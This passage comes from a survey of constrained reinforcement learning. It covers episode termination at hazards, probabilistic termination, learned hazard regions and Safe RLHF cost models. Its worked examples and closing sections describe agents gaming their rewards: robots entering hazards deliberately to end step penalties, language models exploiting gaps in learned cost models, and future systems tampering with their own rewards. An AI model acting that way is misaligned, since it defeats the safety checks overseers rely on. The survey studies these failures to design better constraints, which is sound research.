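The penalty is also too small to keep the robot off risky routes. Suppose a third route takes four moves along the edge of the disc, and the robot slips into the disc with probability q. This route is worth 0.729(1 − q), which is more than the detour's 0.478 if q is below 0.344. The robot would accept a crash on one trip in three to save four moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would still accept a risk of up to 3.9%. A designer who wants fewer crashes has to add an explicit penalty.

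Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their modified Safety Gym task, where collisions ended the episode. The unconstrained learner and the two budget-based methods had short episodes, so the researchers concluded that these agents had learned to collect reward quickly along risky paths.

### Entering the hazard on purpose

Ending the episode on entry can also give the agent a reason to enter the hazard. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 on every move, including the last, and there is no discounting. The eight-move detour returns 1 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.6. Driving into the disc on move 2 returns −0.4, because the episode ends after only two losses of 0.2. The robot therefore enters the hazard deliberately unless the penalty for entering exceeds 0.2.

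| Cost per move | Detour | Enter hazard on move 2 | Penalty needed if entry ends the episode | Penalty needed per hazard step if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None | Any above 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | None | Above 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −1 | Above 2 | Above 1 |

If entering the disc doesn't end the episode, the robot crosses it to reach the goal sooner. Ending the episode on entry deters the robot when the step cost is small, but when the step cost is large, the robot enters the disc to avoid the cost of the remaining steps.

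Ending the episode at the hazard also breaks the equivalence between a discounted goal reward and a step cost, which holds only if an agent that never reaches the goal keeps incurring the cost. Suppose the robot receives −0.1 on each move before reaching the goal, instead of a goal reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the disc ends the episode, entering it on move 2 returns −0.19, while the detour returns −0.522. The robot therefore chooses the disc, although it would have chosen the detour under the goal reward. To restore the equivalence, the designer has to keep applying the step cost after the robot enters the disc, or apply the discounted total of those costs on entry.

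A budget doesn't remove this incentive. With the undiscounted cost of 0.2 per move and a limit of 0.5 on the probability of entering the disc, the robot does best by crashing on half its trips.

Van Havermaet and colleagues found this incentive to fail in a navigation task where every step had a negative reward and failure ended the episode with a reward of 0. CPO, which had a limit on the probability of failure, learned to maximise risk. They then tried a variant of CPO whose reward estimates ignore the reward for entering the unsafe state and don't count the missing later rewards as zeros. This variant failed substantially less often and found shorter paths when it completed the task. The limit was extreme, allowing failure in up to 90% of episodes, but the incentive doesn't depend on the limit.

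### How the sign of the reward matters

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. The agent avoids actions that lead to certain, immediate death if rewards are bounded and never negative, but seeks them if all rewards are negative. Death is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of zero, which stays at zero when the designer shifts all the other rewards up or down.

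In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found the same bias in imitation learning. They studied methods that train a network, called the discriminator, to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and that reward the agent for fooling it. One common reward formula gives only positive rewards, so the agent prolongs the episode, while another gives only negative rewards, which leads the agent to end the episode sooner.

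They illustrate the first problem with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The discriminator's rewards are about 0.30 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0.48 for reaching the goal and roughly zero for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the longer path returns 1.06, so the imitator learns to go back before finishing.

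A positive reward alone can also teach safety. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that gave every action the same score. The robot still achieved about a third of the expert's return without any demonstrations, because the constant reward encouraged it to keep the episode going. The same reward formula failed completely on two robot-arm tasks that had to be finished quickly, even with 600 demonstrations.

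An adversarial imitation learner can learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. An added input marks whether the episode has ended, so the discriminator can score endings as it scores actions. A designer who writes rewards by hand can similarly give the goal and the hazard different values after absorption.

Penalties for other behaviour can also give an agent a reason to end the episode early. A robot penalized for every step it spends on a carpet may drive off a ledge to stop the penalties. Roy and colleagues recommend indicator costs partly because a designer can require the opposite behaviour by swapping the 0s and 1s, without turning a penalty into a bonus. This keeps the incentive from changing direction, but a penalty on each step can still make an early end attractive.

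### Early termination as the whole constraint

If termination deters the agent, a designer might use it in place of a multiplier. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) define the early-terminated MDP for this purpose in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. The agent's state includes its total cost so far. Once that total exceeds the budget, the agent moves to an absorbing state and receives a termination reward that the designer sets.

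In deterministic systems with a fixed time horizon, a low enough termination reward provably gives the same optimal policy as the original constraint. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers termination, so it earns the same total reward in both problems. A policy that exceeds the budget earns some reward before the episode ends and then receives the termination reward, which the designer can lower until exceeding the budget is never worthwhile.

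Early termination can also reduce the experience an agent needs, because the agent doesn't have to learn how to act inside the hazard. Sun and colleagues compare the worst-case loss of reward during learning with and without early termination, for deterministic tasks with finitely many states. If 40 of 100 states are hazardous, their bound gives a loss at least 100/61, or about 1.64, times as large without early termination.

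When entering a hazard ends the episode, early training episodes end almost at once, so the agent sees few states. Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps, to help the agent generalise to unfamiliar states. They tested it in a lava maze where the agent lost 0.1 per step, for at most 32 steps, and received −10 for touching lava, so it could never gain by touching lava to avoid further step penalties. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded.

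| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination, TD3 and recurrent network | 10 | 8 |

This comparison changes the learning algorithm as well as the treatment of lava, so it doesn't show how much termination contributed. A better-controlled test used three simulated walking and hopping robots, with the usual bonus for staying upright removed. Both plain TD3 and the version with the recurrent network learned to move when a fall ended the episode, and neither did when the episode continued after a fall. But these robots had little to gain from falling, and the best policy without a constraint would have avoided falling anyway.

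Sun and colleagues also tried ending episodes at the first cost in tasks that allowed a cost budget. In a task where a car had to reach goals, this gave lower costs and higher rewards than tracking the remaining budget. They point out that ending episodes this way can fail if the agent has to use some of the budget. If a ring of hazard surrounds the start and the goal lies outside it, an agent whose episodes end at the ring never learns what to do beyond it.

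### Termination with a probability

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, end the reward with a probability that grows with the violation. They do not reset the simulator, so the robot keeps moving and can learn to recover. For each constraint i, let c_i be the size of the violation, m_i a running average of the largest recent violation, and p_i the highest termination probability the designer allows. The termination probability for a step is

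δ = max over i of p_i × min(c_i/m_i, 1).

When a violation occurs, the algorithm multiplies the reward on that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. In effect, this lowers the discount factor for one step.

On the two-route robot's short route, both hazard steps are equally deep, so they have the same termination probability δ and together multiply the goal reward by (1 − δ)². The detour takes four extra moves, which multiply the reward by 0.9⁴. The detour is therefore better when δ is above 0.19, because each hazard step then reduces the reward more than two extra moves would. At a discount factor of 0.99, a termination probability of 0.02 is enough to make the detour better.

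The probability δ for a given violation depth changes during training. Suppose the maximum δ is 0.25 and the robot's deepest recent violations are 0.5. A depth of 0.1 then gives δ = 0.05, and the robot crosses the disc. Once its deepest violations have shrunk to 0.1, the same depth gives δ = 0.25, and the robot takes the detour. This scaling keeps small violations from becoming negligible, but it also prevents a designer from reading δ as a fixed measure of harm.

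Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. The probability of ending the reward could reach 1 for knee and body collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, the maximum probability rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The table shows results from simulated walking on flat ground, averaged over four training runs. P3O, described earlier, raises a penalty weight while a constraint is broken.

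| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the reward | 0 | n/a |
| Maximum probability of 1 for every constraint | 0 | n/a |
| Modified P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

They suggest that strict termination failed because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it gets no reward to learn from. Their strict version used Sun and colleagues' termination rule without the recurrent network, so it didn't test the full method. The failure still shows that a rule that works for one patch of lava can fail with dozens of constraints.

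On the real robot, CaT succeeded in 79.4% of attempts on stairs, a slope and a platform, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The robot often would not climb stairs sideways, succeeding in 42.5% of attempts. When following the speed command was made a constraint instead of a reward, the success rate rose to 85%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit more often.

CaT assumes that rewards are never negative. Multiplying negative rewards by 1 − δ would make violations attractive. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this for a walking robot, but in a task with an absorbing goal it can make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. If the two-route robot receives an extra 0.2 per move at a discount factor of 0.9, wandering safely forever returns 2.0, while the detour returns only 1.62. The designer has to keep giving the bonus after arrival, which is equivalent to raising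 the goal reward from 1 to 2.8. The robot then loses the bonus only when it enters the hazard.

### What later work found

Researchers have adopted CaT quickly for robots with many physical limits. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding CaT to existing software requires only scaling the rewards and replacing the end-of-episode flag with δ. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines CaT with examples of natural movement.

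*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) favours the method because δ depends on the worst violation, not the sum, so constraints can be added without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that, as a result, breaking several limits at once is penalised no more than the worst violation alone. A robot already deep in one hazard therefore has no immediate reason to avoid a lesser one.

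*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) derives the objective of methods that end an episode at random with probability δ, and calls 1 − δ the continuation probability. The corresponding constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving these terminations until a random time, with later times less likely, as in discounting. Adding a constant to every reward adds to the objective a term proportional to this survival probability, so the constant acts like a Lagrange multiplier.

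However, a limit on survival probability doesn't cap the total cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the cost can grow without bound while the survival probability stays the same. Suppose each hazard step halves the chance of continuing. An agent that spends one step in the hazard on every trip survives to the end half the time, at an average cost of 1. An agent that avoids the hazard on half its trips and spends 1,000 steps there on the others also survives almost exactly half the time, but its average cost is 500. After the first few hazard steps on a trip, further steps hardly lower the survival probability.

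Experiments on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks reflected this difference. Both algorithms greatly reduced costs compared with an unconstrained learner while keeping competitive rewards. But when a car had to press buttons, one of them either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward at the fixed settings tested. When the Point robot had to reach goals, neither met the budget of 25 after a million steps, though one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3.

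The approach worked better for limits that aren't budgets. One of the algorithms trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk under limits on speed, joint torque, ground force and muscle use. The resulting gait matched human measurements for 62.9% of the walking cycle, compared with 64.6% for a method designed for this problem, and the algorithm reached its best result after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million.

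### The case against ending the episode

A policy that has never trained inside the disc may behave unpredictably there. If a gust pushes a real robot into a flowerbed, the robot still has to drive out, but it has no experience of doing so if training always reset it at the edge. CaT avoids this by letting the simulation continue. A designer can also start some episodes inside the hazard, as long as those episodes don't end immediately.

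Termination also changes what a cost budget means. An indicator cost can total at most 1 per episode, so Safety Gym's budget of 25 would have no effect. The expected total becomes the probability of entry, which is what Geibel and Wysotzki wanted, but it doesn't measure how long the agent would have stayed in the hazard. A limit on the share of steps in the hazard is also misleading, as it was with an absorbing goal, because a crash on move 2 gives a share of 50% and a crash on move 100 gives 1%, although the harm may be the same.

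Many hazards are harmful but survivable, so ending the episode can misrepresent the harm, even though it makes learning easier. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every unsafe terminal state as maximally unsafe, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. Their theory also excludes hazards that the agent survives, and an agent trained on such hazards with their Minmax penalty struggled to combine safety with reward.

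### Which hazards should end an episode

Termination suits hazards that would stop the agent, such as a cliff or a fire that destroys it. The designer should still add an explicit penalty large enough to make entering the hazard worse than any acceptable way of finishing. The software needs to treat this ending as absorption, unlike a time limit, after which the agent could have kept earning reward.

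If the agent can recover and the harm adds up, as with wear on a motor, it makes more sense to apply a cost and let the episode continue. Probabilistic termination suits operating limits that an untrained robot can't avoid breaking, provided that rewards are non-negative and the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. A collision with a person may leave the robot undamaged, but the designer may not want later success to offset the injury. Stopping the reward while the simulation continues would prevent this, and a separate cost could still teach the robot to back away.

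No experiment described here isolates these choices on a task with an absorbing goal. A good comparison would train one algorithm in four ways: resetting the robot when it enters the hazard, stopping its reward without a reset, stopping its reward with some probability, and adding a cost while the reward continues. Each version should run both with a goal reward alone and with step costs, and should get the same number of attempts to tune its penalty. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO, so software for part of this comparison already exists.

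The researchers should then test every policy in the same environment, where entering the hazard doesn't end the episode. They should measure how often the robot reaches the goal, how often it enters the hazard and, when they place it inside, how long it takes to leave. If resetting the robot leads to fewer entries for the same amount of training, then resetting does save experience. If stopping the reward without a reset does as well and the robot also leaves the hazard sooner, there is little reason to reset it.

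## Whether hazard regions can be written by hand or must be learned

Penalties, budgets, reach-avoid scores and termination rules all assume that someone has already specified the hazard region. A disc on a floor is easy to specify by hand. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the harder example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. The hazards for a chatbot that must not give harmful advice are harder still to specify, because they have no location.

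### The objection that constraints only move the problem

The alignment problem is how to get an agent to behave as its user intends. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that a separate cost only moves this problem, since a mistake in the cost can make an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They note that many safety researchers want to learn objectives from human data because handwritten rules may leave out some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it.

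They reply that designers can learn costs from people with the same techniques they use to learn rewards. This is true, but the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a learned cost can also be wrong. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks more easily than rewards, and they expect costs to be easier to learn because separating "dos" from "don'ts" gives the algorithm less to search through. Later experiments have tested the transfer claim.

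### What a misdrawn region does

If the designer of the two-route robot forgets to mark the disc as a hazard, the robot takes the short route without penalty. A better algorithm can't fix this, because a multiplier or a reach-avoid score reflects only the hazards that someone has marked.

A small error in the boundary can also have a large effect. Suppose the robot can move in any direction, the true hazard is a disc of radius 0.5, and the designer draws it with a radius of 0.45. The shortest permitted path goes straight to the drawn edge, follows it round and then goes straight to the goal. It is 3.34 units long, and 0.71 units of it, about a fifth, are inside the true hazard. The same error would not affect a robot that kept well away from the disc, but discounting rewards shorter paths, so the robot passes as close as the drawn boundary allows.

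Drawing the disc too large does much less harm here. With a radius of 0.55, the robot stays out of the true hazard, and its path is only about 1% longer than necessary. A larger region becomes a problem when it blocks the only passage or covers the goal.

### Learning the boundary together with the policy

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose designer knows the form of a safety rule but not its numbers. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position and speed. For example, a rule might say that the robot must always stay between two walls, without saying where the walls are. Their method starts with ten safe and ten unsafe trajectories and then repeats four steps:

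1. Find the numbers that best separate the safe trajectories from the unsafe ones.
2. Train a policy with a Lagrangian method and a cost limit of zero, using the resulting rule as an indicator cost.
3. Run the policy 50 times and have an expert label each run as safe or unsafe.
4. Stop if enough runs are safe, and otherwise add the new labels and start again.

The labels come from the policy's own runs, so they show errors in the places the agent visits. The table compares policies trained with this method to policies trained on the true rule, with results averaged over three training runs.

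| Task | Return, true rule | Return, learned rule | Cost, true rule | Cost, learned rule | Cost, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two walls | 54.9 | 57.0 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 390.3 |
| Reach goals among eight hazards | 11.5 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 24.3 | 48.8 |
| Run below a speed limit | 2,676 | 2,115 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 957.6 |

The learned rules were far better than no rule, but on two tasks the cost was five or six times as high as with the true rule. In the circling task, the true walls were at −1.20 and 1.0, and the method placed them at −0.93 and 1.064. The misplaced left wall only restricted the robot, but the misplaced right wall let it enter a forbidden strip, and the task rewards the robot for circling far from the centre.

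In the task with eight hazards, each a disc of radius 0.4, the learned centres were 0.03 to 0.60 from the true ones. The largest error left about four-fifths of one hazard unmarked. Yet the learned rule misclassified only 5.3% of labelled trajectories. A rule that misses one hazard can still classify a trajectory correctly, for instance if the trajectory also crosses another hazard that the rule does mark.

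The true results may be worse than those in the table. During training, the algorithm calculated costs from the learned rule, and if the reported costs also use that rule, they leave out entries into unmarked parts of the hazards. Yifru and Baheri also replaced the human expert with a program that checked each run against the true rule, so the labels contained no mistakes. The hazard task took about 17 rounds, so a real expert would have had to label about 850 runs.

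### Inferring a region from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from demonstrations by people or agents who already obey it. If an expert takes the two-route robot's detour although the short route yields more reward, something on the short route must be forbidden. But this single demonstration doesn't show which position there is forbidden.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds on this reasoning. Its method generates trajectories with a lower cost than the expert's demonstration, treats them as unsafe, and looks for an unsafe region consistent with both the demonstrations and the generated trajectories. The learned region is guaranteed to lie within the true unsafe region, so the agent never avoids a place needlessly, but the rest of the hazard may remain unmarked. A cautious designer would want the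 opposite guarantee, that everything outside the learned region is safe.

Inferring hazard regions from demonstrations also depends on knowing what the expert wanted. An expert might take a detour because the direct route is forbidden or because there is something valuable along the way. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so methods generally assume the reward is known and look for the smallest constraint that fits.

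Even a perfect learner may not recover the hazard itself. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, one common approach recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable (everything outside the viability kernel). An expert driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable, so the demonstrations look the same whether the driver is avoiding only the tree or all of those states.

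They tested this on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. The learned region was larger for the version with weaker speed and steering control, as the theory predicts. The errors came partly from safe places that the expert rarely visited.

This larger region is useful for training the same car, because a penalty there applies as soon as failure becomes certain, but it is less useful for a different car. The car in the fallen-tree example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A car that brakes at 12 metres per second squared needs only 16.7 metres, but a region learned from the first car would still treat being 20 metres from the tree at that speed as hazardous.

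### Whether learned costs transfer better than rewards

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) question the need for a separate cost. Their simplified method, which uses techniques for inferring rewards, matched or outperformed earlier constraint inference methods on a range of simulated control tasks.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned cost with a learned correction to the reward, and shows how the correction can fail when the task changes. Suppose an unsafe path gives a reward of 2 and a safe path gives 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.1 for the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the unsafe path's reward to 0.9. If a new task gives 2.1 for the unsafe path and 0.9 for the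 safe one, the same correction leaves the unsafe path with 1.0, so the agent takes it, whereas a ban on the unsafe state would still rule that path out.

They then tested both methods in new versions of four grid worlds, where random actions were twice as common and the goal reward rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents with the transferred costs reached zero cost and nearly the expert's reward, while agents with the transferred corrections entered forbidden cells. This supports Ray and colleagues, but a fixed penalty works worst when the goal reward rises, and a designer who expected that change could have made the penalty larger.

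The guarantee behind this result covers only bans, where the cost budget is zero, and only places that are unsafe in both the old task and the new one. With a budget above zero, a transferred cost can fail too, though Yue and colleagues argue that it is still more robust to changes in the reward. Learning a cost also takes more data. Their upper bound on the samples needed is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9.

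Costs have also transferred between robots. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned a constraint from a four-legged robot and applied it to a point robot and to a copy of the first robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance, which they did not with either of two alternative methods. Work by Qadri and colleagues suggests that such transfers are easiest when the robots can stop or turn quickly, because the states that make failure inevitable are then almost the same as the hazard states.

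### Asking about dangers the agent has not met

Demonstrations and labelled runs contain little information about states that were never visited. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) by asking people about imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to generate trajectories that the agent has never taken. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels.

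ReQueST asks the user about four kinds of trajectory: those on which the networks disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those unlike any the user has already seen. Asking about the highest predicted rewards directly addresses misdrawn regions, because it finds the behaviour that training would favour and lets the user correct it before the agent acts.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square while avoiding a trap near the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training but beside the trap in the final test. Two comparison methods, which collected feedback only on places the agent had visited, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

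This test favoured ReQueST. The simulated users always gave the right label, and the method could query any position in the square, including ones the agent couldn't reach from its start. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check in which this freedom would help. In a car-racing game, however, realistic trajectories worked best.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people. An agent saw a simulated arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. They then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by that model and drawing a curve for each to show how good or dangerous every moment was.

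The final ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A standard learner collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, all of them mistakes by the contractors. Removing the trajectories with falls from the data made no significant difference to the final agent's safety, so the training data didn't have to include real accidents.

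The method depends on people recognising danger as it approaches. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some hazards arise without warning, such as when a robot opens its gripper while holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. They also combine danger and progress in a single learned reward, so their results don't show whether a separate learned cost would have done better.

### Rules in ordinary language

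A designer might also state the rule in words. Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld to test this, with 984 written constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some limit how often the agent may enter a hazard, some set a minimum distance from it, and some apply only after a certain event. For example, one constraint bans the agent from water after it has walked on grass.

Their agent has two parts. An interpreter reads the text and the agent's surroundings, marks the forbidden cells, and predicts how many violations the text allows. A policy network uses these outputs to choose actions. The interpreter learns from the true violations in randomly generated runs, and the researchers freeze it before the agent starts a new task.

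Training used 80% of the texts, and testing used the rest with different rewards. In the grid world, for example, the reward for a key changed from 3 to −3. The agent could adapt its policy to the new rewards but received no signal about true violations. It earned up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. A network that processed the text and the surroundings together, without marking forbidden cells, transferred poorly, which is further evidence that keeping the constraint separate helps when the task changes.

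The workers who wrote HazardWorld's texts had already been told which object to avoid and by how much, so it doesn't test whether people can say what is dangerous. The test used new wordings of the same kinds of constraint. For the robot, the interpreter only had to identify the type of object, since the sensors supplied its position. Ordinary language makes a rule easier to state, but the agent can still walk through lava if the person writing the rule forgets to mention it.

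### Language models and learned cost models

With language models, designers have no distance from a hazard to measure. Moving a decimal point in a recommended dose can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one, although the two texts are almost identical. Designers usually use a learned cost model instead, a network that scores how harmful a response is.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. Dai and others introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to separate helpfulness from harm. They collected separate comparisons for each and trained a reward model r on one set and a cost model c on the other. For a prompt x and a response y, the problem is to

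maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

This is a constrained MDP with a budget of d. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Safe RLHF solves it with PPO and a self-adjusting multiplier, and adds a term that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

The cost can be negative, which changes what a budget of zero means. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), a cost above zero marks a response as harmful, so the score works like a safety margin with the sign reversed. Nine responses at −1 and one at +9 have an average cost of zero, so they meet the budget even though one of them is very harmful. With an indicator cost, a budget of zero would rule that response out.

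Newer methods mostly change how the constraint works. The 2025 work on high-confidence constraints replaces the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other approaches. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that good responses can't simply offset bad ones, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* goes back to a fixed penalty.

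These changes make the constraint stricter or easier to apply, but they can't prevent a harm that the cost model misses. The high-confidence work measured harmfulness with its own trained cost model, so its results only show how well responses meet the limit as scored by that model. If the cost model gives a low score to a dangerous answer in an unusual style, the language model can give that answer and still satisfy the guarantee. Training may make such answers more common if they earn high rewards, just as the robot follows the edge of a disc drawn too small.

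### What would show that a learned region can be trusted

A convincing test would use a simulator where the researchers know the true hazard and hide it from the learner. They would train the same algorithm on the true region, a region drawn by hand, and one learned from people's labels, allowing equal hours of human work for the last two. They would then count how often each agent enters the true hazard. Measuring accuracy on randomly chosen states isn't enough, because a trained agent spends its time near the boundary and in any gaps in the specified region.

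The researchers should count entries again after changing the goal reward, the starting point and the robot's brakes. If the learned region leads to no more entries than the handwritten one in all these conditions, the objection that it only moves the problem is much weaker. If the learned region does well only on the original task, a designer would have to collect new labels for each change.

For a language model, no simulator contains the true hazard region. People who didn't label the training data should judge responses that the finished model produces and the cost model accepts. If they check 3,000 independently sampled responses and find no harm, one can be 95% confident that the rate of harm they would recognise is below about 0.1% for prompts of that kind. Researchers would need to repeat the check after further training, because the language model may have found new gaps in the cost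 model.

Such checks work only for harms that people can recognise. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't detect, and they point to research on helping people supervise behaviour too complex to judge unaided.
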